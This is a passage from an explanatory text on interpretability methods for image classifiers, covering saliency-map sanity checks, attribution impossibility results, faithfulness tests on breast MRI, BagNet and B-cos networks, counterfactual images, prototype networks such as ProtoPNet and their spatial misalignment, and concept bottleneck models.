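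This is less of a problem for vision transformers. They cut an image into square patches and process the patches as a list, so software can drop a patch without painting anything over it. In the flatworm example, a transformer either kept its original answer or gave one that fitted the visible parts. For other networks, researchers often try several fillings. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its test scores over black, average-coloured and blurred reference images. The result then depends less on any one of them, but it isn't obvious that averaging over three artificial fillings better approximates missing pixels.

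### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

A map can look convincing without depending much on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing networks' learned weights with random numbers, starting at the final layer and working back, and redrawing the maps at each stage. A fully randomised network has learned nothing, so a map that reflects what the original network learned should change substantially. They tested Inception v3, a large classifier of everyday photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and items of clothing.

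The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change for any of the networks, however many layers were random. The stripes and pointed ears on the Guided Grad-CAM map of the cat are therefore weak evidence that the network used them, because guided backpropagation would produce such details for an untrained network too.

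Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. On the maps of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of the pixels by absolute value also stayed similar, but when they kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. So the map had lost its information about which pixels counted for the class and which against, but a viewer would mostly notice the outline.

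The formula partly explains why the outline survives. With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's brightness by an average gradient. The background of a digit image has brightness 0, so the product there is always zero and the map takes the shape of the digit. Convolution has a similar effect. Adebayo and colleagues show that even one layer with random weights produces gradients that stand out at edges. Several of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model or training data.

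In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the shuffled training data but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence. They write that an analyst could also have mistaken the maps from integrated gradients for those of a properly trained network.

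*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome of the test depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, the outline of that object is a plausible map for both trained and untrained networks. The paper instead used pictures that combined objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both marked the relevant object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for the untrained ones, so both methods passed the test.

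This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but someone with a picture of one object still can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Passing the randomisation test doesn't prove much either. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass easily, since its maps would change whenever the weights did.

### A limit on maps that add up

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, for methods like integrated gradients, we cannot in general conclude from a positive value on a map that a brighter pixel would raise the score, or from a zero that the pixel makes no difference. People tend to read maps in both of these ways.

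A pixel can have the same value on the maps for two models even though changing it affects their outputs differently. If an image has only one pixel, completeness requires the pixel's value on the map to equal the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. Suppose the pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and the baseline is black. Model A's output equals the brightness. Model B's output rises from 0 to 0.7 at a brightness of 0.4, then falls steeply, reaching 0.5 at a brightness of 0.5. The pixel's value on the map is therefore 0.5 for both models. But if the pixel brightens to 0.55, A's output rises to 0.55 and B's falls to 0.4. The plain gradient shows this difference, since it is +1 for A and −2 for B.

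The theorem extends this to many features. It covers methods that are complete and also linear, which means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the value that it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a standard implementation of Shapley values, have both properties. Suppose a user wants to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near an image, such as "the score rises with this feature" and "it falls". Specificity is the probability that her rule keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first when the second is true, in each case for the least favourable model. Any rule that uses only the map satisfies

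specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin and ignoring the map scores 0.5 on both, so using the map is not guaranteed to be better than guessing. The proof assumes that the baseline can lie outside the range the user asks about, and that the models are flexible enough to bend between the baseline and that range, as neural networks are. It does not apply to linear models, for which these methods give the right answer.

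This result covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data had learned simpler functions.

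The image experiments treated each pixel as a feature, but few people read maps one pixel at a time. A bright area over a tumour might be informative even if the values of its individual pixels are not. However, the theorem covers groups of features, so in principle it applies to larger regions too.

They advise deciding on a question and then testing it on the model directly. To find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a classifier, one can vary the watermark and watch the output. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the aim is to detect an effect of at least 1% when a pixel varies by up to 5% of its range. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect from a single pixel about 92% of the time. Detecting one from ten pixels together more than 90% of the time would take roughly 20,000 trials. The number of trials grows exponentially with the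 number of pixels, so the method is practical for a small watermark but not for a whole photograph.

### A test on breast scans in 2026

Researchers don't agree on how to measure whether a map is faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several measures that are not equivalent, including the fall in the prediction when the top features are missing and the fall when only the top features remain. Another measure is whether the values add up to the change in output, a test that integrated gradients passes by definition.

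In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show that even one such measure can give very different results depending on how the tester removes pixels. They trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and compared seven saliency methods on 116 test scans. For each method, they removed patches in order of supposed importance, recorded the model's confidence after every 5%, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A lower area is better because it means confidence fell quickly. They removed patches in four ways: painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the darkest value in the scan, or hiding them from the transformer's internal calculations (attention masking).

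| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout combines gradients with the weights a transformer uses to pass information between patches, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. With black patches, Grad-CAM was barely distinguishable from a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, both were clearly better than random. Both tests used the same scans and maps, so someone who tested only with black patches might have concluded that the maps were useless.

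Poolpol and colleagues trust attention masking most because it removes the patch from the calculation and leaves the rest of the scan unaltered. That seems reasonable, though attention masking only works for transformers. Their classifier was also weak, at 57% accuracy, and they tested only one task. The result still shows that the best maps carry some information about the model. It also supports their warning against judging maps by eye. In an example with a malignant tumour, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, but their scores differed considerably.

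### The husky and the flute

Even a map that accurately shows which pixels matter to a network may explain little about how the network uses them. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two maps, one of the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one of the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. Both highlight the dog, but neither shows how the network gets from those pixels to "husky" or why they would count as evidence for a flute. She adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct class, so readers don't notice that the map for a wrong class would look equally convincing.

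Maps for different classes can differ. When a picture contains both a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM marks the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". In the breast scans, class-specific Grad-CAM had an area of 0.336 with attention masking, while a version averaged over the three classes had 0.475, not far from the random baseline of 0.512. The class-specific maps therefore probably contained information about the class. Rudin's main point still holds, though, because two diagnoses can depend on the same lesion. A radiologist who sees the lesion highlighted does not learn whether its shape, margin or brightness mattered.

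Defenders of these maps usually argue that they can still show which parts of an image a model doesn't use, and Rudin accepts that they can be useful for this. A map for "pneumonia" that is dark over the lungs and bright over a hospital's label in the corner is informative even without further detail. But a dark area doesn't prove that the model didn't use that part of the image. The gradient can be zero because the output has flattened, and integrated gradients gives zero to a black wing if the baseline is black. It is better to treat a dark area as a reason to alter that part of the image and see whether the output changes.

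One response is to name the regions of the map, as *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) does. It divides the image into concepts such as "yellow beak" and weights each one by how much the class probability falls when its region is set to zero. A name describes a region better than a bright spot does, but zeroing the region brings back the baseline problem, because the zeroed pixels are still part of the model's input and can affect its prediction.

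### Maps that are exact by construction

Some networks don't need a separate method to draw the map, because the map is part of the calculation. ResNet-50 comes close to this. Its last step averages over the 7-by-7 grid and then takes a weighted sum for each class. Taking the weighted sum at each of the 49 positions and then averaging gives the same score, so the 49 sums form a map that accounts for the class score exactly. Grad-CAM generalises this idea.

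But it is exact only about positions on the grid. By the last layer, each position's receptive field covers nearly the whole photograph, so a high value in the upper left cell may come from something in the lower right corner. The heat maps that some models produce for their stored examples have the same weakness.

BagNet, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, fixes this by limiting the receptive field. They replaced most of the 3-by-3 windows in a ResNet-50 with 1-by-1 windows, so information spreads much less between neighbouring positions. In the three versions of BagNet, each final position depends on a patch of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels square. The network gives each patch a score for every class, then averages each class's scores over all patches. If one of 100 patches scores 8 for "tench", a kind of fish, it contributes exactly 0.08 to the average for that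 class.

With patches 33 pixels wide, BagNet had the correct class among its top five answers for 87.6% of photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. VGG-16, the ordinary network that Selvaraju and colleagues used for their box test, reached 89.1%. Few people would have guessed from the accuracy alone that some of BagNet's high-scoring patches for the tench showed fingers, which are in the photographs because anglers like to pose holding up their catch.

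A BagNet map shows definitively which regions of an image add nothing to a class's total score, because every patch in those regions scores zero for that class. The map also shows small patches instead of blurred areas, which makes it easier to guess what mattered. The reader still has to guess because a patch of 33 by 33 pixels has 3,267 brightness values, and a deep network turns them into a score in a way that nobody can follow. BagNet also can't use the arrangement of distant parts, such as whether the head is above the tail.

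B-cos networks, which Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele introduced in 2022, keep the large receptive fields and change the basic calculation instead. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the results. A B-cos unit uses weights of length 1 and shrinks that sum when the inputs and the weights point in different directions:

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (w·x)

Suppose B = 2 and the inputs are (3, 4), which have length 5. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the inputs, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. Weights of (1, 0) give a cosine of 0.6 and a weighted sum of 3, so the output is only 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. A unit of this kind responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images.

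For any given input, the shrinking factor is a number, so the second unit behaves as if its weights were (0.6, 0), and its output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Layers of such units combine into a single weighted sum that exactly equals the network's output, with one weight for each brightness value in the image. When Böhle and colleagues displayed these weights as pictures, the pictures tended to resemble the object in the photograph. The networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

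The advantage of B-cos networks comes from the pressure on their weights to resemble the input, not from the exactness of the weighted sum. An ordinary network that turns negative totals into zero and has no added constants also equals a weighted sum of its pixels for any given image, with the gradient as the weights, but the randomisation tests showed how misleading a picture of those terms can be. The weights in a B-cos network also change with the image, so the terms for one image do not reliably predict what a different one would score.

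### Counterfactual images

A map marks a place, whereas a counterfactual image shows a change. It is a version of a photograph that differs just enough to alter the model's answer. If a skin lesion must become darker before the classifier calls it melanoma, then darkness probably matters to the classifier, which a bright spot over the lesion could not have shown. For a photograph x, a model f and a desired answer y′, one looks for the image x′ that minimises

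distance(x, x′) + λ × Loss(f(x′), y′)

where λ sets how much the new answer matters compared with staying close to the original. A search over all possible images, however, tends to find faint patterns that nobody can see. The result would be a correct counterfactual and useless as an explanation.

A generative model, a network that has learned to produce images like those in a training set, restricts the search to realistic pictures. In one common design, the first part compresses the photograph into a shorter list of numbers, and the second part generates a picture from that list and a requested classifier output, such as "melanoma, 90%". Training has three goals: a separate network should be unable to distinguish the generated pictures from real photographs, the classifier should give each picture the requested output, and requesting the original output should return roughly the original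 photograph. The user can then request 10%, 30%, 50% and so on, and see what changes in the picture.

Alex DeGrave and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that look like it. They generated pairs of images, one of which the classifier rated as more likely to be melanoma than the other, and asked dermatologists to describe the differences. Some differences were in features that dermatologists also rely on, such as the pattern of pigment within the lesion. Others were undesirable, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the whole photograph.

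Colour balance, for example, has no location, so a saliency map would miss it or at best highlight the whole image. A map might have marked the surrounding skin, but it would not have shown whether the skin's texture, its colour or the hair on it made the difference.

The main objection is that the generator may change several things at once. If most melanoma photographs in its training set came from a clinic with bluish lighting, it may have learned to draw melanomas that are both darker and bluer. The classifier might respond only to the darkness, but a dermatologist who compared the pictures would see both changes and might report both. To separate them, someone has to make each change alone. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

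| Version of the photograph | Classifier's melanoma score |
|---|---|
| Original | 20% |
| Darker lesion only | 58% |
| Bluer light only | 21% |
| Both | 60% |

Here the blue light hardly matters, although it is plainly visible in the generated picture. This check is easy for lighting because ordinary editing software can shift a photograph's colour balance. It is much harder for skin texture, because no simple tool alters only that, and a second generator could introduce its own side effects.

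The generator also can't show that a classifier depends on a detail the generator never learned to draw, such as a rare type of scar. Because its pictures have to look real and differ visibly, this kind of audit is unlikely to detect a classifier's use of faint patterns spread over the whole image.

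## Comparison with stored examples

Rudin's work on images starts from the premise that experts justify visual judgements by picking out parts of a picture and likening them to typical examples. A birdwatcher might defend an identification by pointing out that the bird's crown is streaked like that of a clay-coloured sparrow in a field guide. Radiologists compare a suspected tumour with known ones. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which Rudin co-wrote, bases its definition of interpretability on this practice. Under that definition, explaining an answer means showing which part of the new image resembles which part of a stored one. The paper calls the stored part a prototype, and researchers call the general approach case-based reasoning.

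The premise is about how people describe their reasoning, which may not be how they recognise a bird. This does little to weaken the definition, because someone who questions an answer needs reasons she can check, and a resemblance between two pictures seems easy to check. A prototype can also add information to a saliency map. If the map marks a husky's head, a photograph of another husky's head at least suggests what about the head mattered.

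### How ProtoPNet scores a bird

Chen and colleagues built a network, ProtoPNet, whose prototypes come from training photographs. A backbone first turns a photograph, cropped to the bird, into a grid of 7 by 7 positions with, for example, 128 activations at each. Every prototype is also a list of 128 numbers. The network subtracts the prototype from the activations at a position, squares the differences and adds them up. This gives the squared distance, d², which it converts into a similarity:

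similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. The similarity is large when the activations nearly match the prototype, and it falls towards zero as the distance between them grows. The network computes the similarity at all 49 positions and keeps only the largest value for each prototype, so a match can occur anywhere in the photograph. It then computes a weighted sum of these values for each species.

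The following invented example has two activations per position instead of 128, three positions instead of 49, and ε = 0.0001. The three middle columns give the squared distances.

| Prototype | Head of the new bird (0.9, 0.2) | Wing (0.3, 0.8) | Branch (0.1, 0.1) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker's head (0.9, 0.3) | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 4.61 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker's wing (0.3, 0.6) | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 3.26 |
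| Hairy woodpecker's head (0.6, 0.2) | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 2.49 |

The red-bellied woodpecker's head differs from the new bird's head by 0 on one activation and 0.1 on the other. The squared distance is therefore 0.01, and the similarity is log(1.01/0.0101) = log(100), or 4.61. If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the red-bellied woodpecker scores about 7.9 and the hairy woodpecker about 2.5. With only these two species, the network would give the red-bellied woodpecker a probability of 99.5%. For a real photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues report similarities of 6.499 for the head and 4.392 for the wing.

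They describe the result as a "scoring sheet" for each species, and the last step works like the recidivism card, with ten lines per species, but the inputs to the sum are harder to check. A clerk can check whether a man was 22 when he left prison, but nobody can tell by looking at a bird that its head is at a squared distance of 0.01 from a stored head, because the distance is between two lists of activations that a deep network computed. The user can only compare the two pictures and trust that they correspond to the numbers.

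### How a prototype gets its picture

At the start of training, a prototype is an arbitrary list of numbers that matches no photograph. Chen and colleagues first adjust the prototypes and the backbone together to minimise

classification loss + λ₁ × clustering cost + λ₂ × separation cost

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two costs matter. For each training image, the clustering cost takes the smallest squared distance between any position in the image and any prototype of the correct species. The separation cost takes the smallest squared distance to any prototype of a wrong species and puts a minus sign in front of it. Both are averages over all training images. The invented woodpecker would contribute 0.01 to the clustering cost and −0.09 to the separation cost. Minimising the total therefore draws each bird towards at least one prototype of its own species and away from those of other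 species.

During this stage, Chen and colleagues hold the weights at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. The woodpecker's resemblance to the hairy woodpecker's head would therefore lower its red-bellied woodpecker score by about 1.25 points, which further pushes the network during training to distinguish the two heads.

The next step, projection, links each prototype to a picture. The software searches all training photographs of the prototype's species for the position where the backbone's activations are closest to the prototype, then replaces the prototype with those activations. Chen and colleagues prove that projection cannot change a correct answer if it moves the prototypes only slightly and the correct species is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per species, their formula requires a lead of at least 13.9 points, so the guarantee does not cover narrow leads.

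The last step adjusts the weights, with a penalty that pushes the negative ones towards zero. The penalty is meant to avoid reasoning of the form "this is a hairy woodpecker because it doesn't have a red-bellied woodpecker's head", which is harder to follow than a list of resemblances.

To display a prototype, the software enlarges its 7-by-7 similarity map to the size of the training photograph and crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. It uses the same enlarged map to mark the matching part of a new photograph. The method is easier to apply because nobody has to label beaks or wings, but without those labels, nothing forces a prototype to be a body part. Chen and colleagues found that some prototypes showed background, and that these usually had close matches in several species, so the software could find and remove them.

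### Whole images, trees and transformers

An earlier network, published by Oscar Li and colleagues in 2018, used prototypes of whole images. The prototypes did not come from particular photographs, so displaying them required a decoder, a second network that turns a list of activations back into a picture. According to Chen and colleagues, the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures after training on natural images. Whole-image prototypes are also less specific, because "this bird looks like that bird" leaves open whether the head or the wing mattered. But they avoid a serious difficulty for ProtoPNet, which is working out which part of a photograph a prototype refers to.

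ProtoTree, which Meike Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the sum with a decision tree. Each branching point has one prototype. The similarity to it, exp(−d²), lies between 0 and 1 and is the weight given to the right-hand branch. If d² is 0.1, about 90% goes to the right and 10% to the left. Different species share prototypes, so the tree needs fewer of them. But a path through the tree can also depend on what a bird lacks, the kind of reasoning that Chen and colleagues tried to remove. ProtoPool also shares prototypes between species but keeps the sum, and TesNet projects the activations onto each prototype instead of measuring a distance.

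Prototype models for vision transformers compare prototypes with the square image patches that the transformer processes. ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT restrict each prototype to a neighbourhood of patches. PDiscoFormer, a related design, first divides the object into a fixed set of parts.

### Similar activations and similar appearance

Chen and colleagues stress that ProtoPNet's explanations, unlike post hoc ones, are part of the classification. This is true of the arithmetic, since anyone with the similarity scores and the weights can recompute the answer. But users see pictures, which are accurate explanations only if parts with similar activations look alike to a person and the rectangles cover whatever the network compared.

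In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption that image regions a network scores as similar also look similar to people. They altered a photograph in which a ProtoPNet had correctly matched a bird's head with a stored head, so that the similarity to the stored head rose at the bird's stomach and fell at its head. No brightness value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a difference too small for people to see. In their examples, the network still named the right species, but it now matched the stored head with the stomach.

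They tried to move matches in this way in 200 photographs that the network had classified correctly, and succeeded in 99.5% of them with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. This count is lenient because it includes any photograph in which they moved at least one of the five strongest matches. Training the networks on deliberately altered images reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34.

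Noise like this does not occur by accident, and most image classifiers are vulnerable to it. But the explanation became absurd while the answer stayed correct, so good accuracy is no evidence that the matches make sense.

The other experiment did not involve an attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and compressed their photographs as JPEGs at 20% quality, which leaves traces that people barely notice. Something similar could happen if a hospital's pictures of two diseases came from different machines. With a ResNet-34 backbone, the network was 82.1% accurate on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 46.1% accurate on the originals. The photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so the whole drop came from the species whose photographs were compressed in only the first test. Accuracy for those species must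 have fallen by about 72 percentage points.

The network had evidently learned to use the traces of compression, but its explanations showed parts of birds beside similar-looking parts of other birds. A user would have agreed with the matches and missed the real reason for the answer. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed training photographs at random, regardless of species, accuracy was about the same on both test sets (76.6% and 77.7%) and the similarities became steadier, though still not completely steady. This fix takes little work, but someone has to suspect compression before trying it.

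One reply is to describe what each prototype responds to, as Nauta, Jutte and colleagues do in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020). Their method changes the hue, saturation, contrast, texture or shape of a whole image and records how the similarity to each prototype changes. In an invented example, a bird's crown has a similarity of 4.6 to a stored crown. If this falls to 1.2 when the hue changes but only to 4.4 when the texture changes, the match depends mainly on colour.

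However, the method only covers properties that someone has thought to vary, and compression is not one of them. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) accept that such descriptions help, but write that some similarities between patches remain unintelligible.

### Rectangles in the wrong place

Like Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet stretches a 7-by-7 map over the photograph, although each position's receptive field covers nearly the whole image. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how badly this can go wrong. The image has 3 by 3 pixels, all 0 except for a 1 in the top left corner. One layer shifts every pixel one place down and to the right, which moves the 1 to the centre. The next layer does the same but keeps only the four corners, so the output is a 2-by-2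 grid with the 1 in the bottom right. The stretched map therefore highlights the bottom right of the image, although the only pixel that had any effect is in the top left.

This proves that the error is possible, but trained networks might rarely make it. Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the stretched maps of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two saliency methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and the researchers multiplied this average by the image. Prototype relevance propagation (PRP) starts from the similarity and works back through the layers, dividing it among each layer's inputs. They deleted up to 2% of an image's pixels in the order each method gave, and measured how much of the similarity remained. The table gives the average share that remained over the course of the deletion, for the training photographs from which the prototypes came. A lower share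 is better, and 100% would mean that the deleted pixels made no difference.

| Network (ResNet-50 backbone) | Stretched map | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 39% | 37% | 31% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 46% | 34% | 31% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 98% | 91% | 77% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 96% | 88% | 75% |

For ProtoTree, deleting the pixels that the stretched map marked as most important hardly affected the match. Deleting them affected ProtoPNet's matches much more, at least on birds. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest this is because ProtoPNet's bird photographs were cropped, so even a random guess would often hit the bird.

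Xu-Darme and colleagues also counted how many prototypes seemed to show background, meaning that less than 5% of the marked pixels were on the bird. For ProtoTree, the figure was 35.4% with its own stretched maps, 0.5% with PRP and 8.7% with SmoothGrad. Someone who relied on ProtoTree's own maps would have concluded that it often compared backgrounds instead of birds. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite earlier work showing the opposite mistake, in which ProtoPNet's imprecise pictures hid the network's reliance on an irrelevant mark in the image, such as a watermark.

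The true share of background prototypes is uncertain, because PRP and SmoothGrad are post hoc methods and give different results. PRP does better on the deletion test. But the network's computation was supposed to be its own explanation, and people now need a saliency map to see what the network compared.

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) measures the problem without relying on another map. For each test photograph, the benchmark finds the strongest match, draws a rectangle around it, and searches for small changes outside the rectangle that weaken the match as much as possible. If the network used only what is inside the rectangle, these changes would have no effect. In an ordinary ProtoPNet, the similarity fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%.

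They also propose a remedy in which the network processes each training image twice, once in full and once with everything outside the marked area hidden, and the loss penalizes any difference between the two similarity maps. The training also masks random parts of the images. The table gives each network's results before and after the version of this training that worked best for it. The shift is the share of the old and new rectangles' combined area that lies in only one of them.

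| Network | Shift of the rectangle | Loss of similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% → 8.5% | 23.7% → 1.7% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% → 20.7% | 6.5% → 1.7% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% → 30.0% | 11.2% → 8.4% |
| TesNet | 16.0% → 9.0% | 3.4% → 0.1% |

The remedy greatly improved ProtoPNet's result on the test, while its accuracy on unaltered photographs barely changed, at 76.5%. TesNet did well even without the remedy, which Sacha and colleagues attribute mainly to its use of projections instead of distances. The test is based on the worst change found, so it doesn't measure how much the surroundings contribute in an ordinary photograph, but designers can still use the result as a number to improve.

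Wolf and colleagues' method, ProtoPFaith, keeps the trained network but changes how each pixel's contribution is calculated. It drops the logarithm from the similarity and uses Shapley values to divide the squared distance among the pixels, so that their shares add up to the change in distance relative to a baseline image. Exact Shapley values would take far too long to compute for a photograph, so the method approximates them.

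They tested it on the training images that had supplied the prototypes, where the distance starts at zero. They removed the most important pixels first and recorded how much the distance grew. On their measure of this growth, ProtoPFaith scored 3.72 for birds and 8.82 for chest X-rays, while the stretched maps scored 0.0004 and 0.0014. This gap is far larger than the one Xu-Darme and colleagues found for ProtoPNet. The logarithm may partly explain this. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 halves the similarity from its maximum of 9.2, so deleting nearly irrelevant pixels can look damaging when measured by similarity but harmless when measured by distance.

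The new pictures are less reassuring than the old ones. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the prototypes draw on most of the image, including large areas of background. On the X-rays, all the prototypes included general anatomy such as the heart and spine. If so, "this wing looks like that wing" poorly summarizes what the network compares. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are harder to interpret, and describe this as a trade-off for making them faithful.

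The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies that a pixel's share of the distance also does not necessarily predict how the distance would change if the pixel changed slightly.

### Parts that the network sees alone

A better picture can show that a prototype draws on most of the image, but it can't prevent this. One way to prevent it is to let the network see each part without the rest. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, first used this approach to test existing networks with transformer backbones. A transformer mixes information between all patches, so the activations at a bird's wing may also contain information about its head. The researchers took the regions that each network gave as its explanation and processed each one with all other patches removed. The table shows accuracy on the bird photographs.

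| Network | Normal operation | Regions alone | Regions alone, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

Guessing among 200 species would give 0.5% accuracy, so ProtoViT was close to chance. Part of each drop in accuracy may have occurred because the networks were not trained on isolated fragments, much as blacked-out squares can cause errors in an ordinary classifier. Retraining the last layers on isolated regions helps to separate this effect from a lack of information in the regions. PDiscoFormer recovered almost completely, which suggests that its regions contain most of the information it needs, but ProtoPNet and the two other prototype networks did not. The choice of regions also matters, since ProtoViT reached 44.8% when Tomczyk and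 colleagues gave it the parts that their own network uses.

They also painted over each explained part with the image's average colour. ProtoPNet still assigned the parts 83.7% of their original evidence, so this remaining evidence must have come mostly from elsewhere in the image.

Their own network, IsoPartFormer, works under this restriction from the start. It divides the bird into six parts without part labels, and a transformer processes each part separately. The network then compares each part with a learned prototype for every species. Some evidence depends on two parts together, such as a pale head above a dark wing, so the network also processes each of the 15 possible pairs and gives each pair its own prototype. A species' score is the sum of these 21 terms, and each term depends only on the patches in its part or pair.

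The largest version was 91.9% accurate on birds, compared with 92.6% for the same design without isolation. The rank correlation between the contribution its explanations assigned to a part and the actual effect of removing that part from the image was 0.94, while none of the other networks exceeded 0.34.

This is the best answer so far to the objection about place, and it reduces accuracy only slightly. However, the network assigns patches to the wing using features computed from the whole image, so the surroundings can still influence where a part begins and ends, even though they cannot add evidence to it afterwards.

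Isolating a part of an image does not ensure that the network compares what people see in it. The network still turns an isolated wing into a list of activations and compares that list with another. If the photographs of half the species were compressed, the image of the wing would contain traces of compression, and in Tomczyk and colleagues' sum the wing would correctly receive credit for evidence that no birdwatcher could see.

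It remains unclear how to show that a person and a network find two parts similar for the same reason. People can rate how alike the matched pictures look, but a high rating would not have revealed the compression. Varying one property at a time can reveal such a reason, but only if someone has already named that property.

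## Named attributes between image and answer

One remedy is to name the properties in advance and train the network to predict them. The scorecard for breast cancer also uses named properties, but a radiologist identifies them. A concept bottleneck model uses a network instead. It first predicts concepts, which are attributes that people can name and recognise, and then predicts the answer by summing their contributions, as the scorecard does.

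Concepts can be properties of a whole scene ("sunny"), objects and their parts ("beak"), or colours, materials and textures, according to *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024). By the most common definition in that survey, a concept is anything that natural language can describe. An explanation built from concepts uses words people already share, but someone has to choose those words and, in the original version, label thousands of photographs with them.

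### From photograph to concepts to species

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes them as two functions. In the simplest version, a concept encoder g turns the image x into a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, which approximates the probability that the concept is present. A label predictor f then uses only these scores to compute a probability for each class. Each training image needs a class label y and a list of concept labels c.

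There are three ways to train the two functions. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and g learns separately to predict them, so the two meet only when the model is in use. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's scores, which lets f allow for g's habitual mistakes. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

species loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ × concept loss(g(x), c)

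where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Joint training also lets a wrong species change the concept scores, which turns out to be important.

To take an invented example, the downy woodpecker has a short bill and spots on its outer tail feathers, while the similar hairy woodpecker has a bill nearly as long as its head.

| Concept | Network's score | Weight for hairy | Weight for downy |
|---|---|---|---|
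| Bill nearly as long as the head | 0.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Spotted outer tail feathers | 0.6 | 0 | 3 |
| White back | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The hairy woodpecker gets 6 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 points and the downy gets 3 × 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.7, so the model answers "downy" with a probability of 65%. A birdwatcher sees in the photograph that the bill is long and replaces 0.2 with 1. The hairy woodpecker's total rises to 6.9, and the model now answers "hairy" with a probability of 98.5%.

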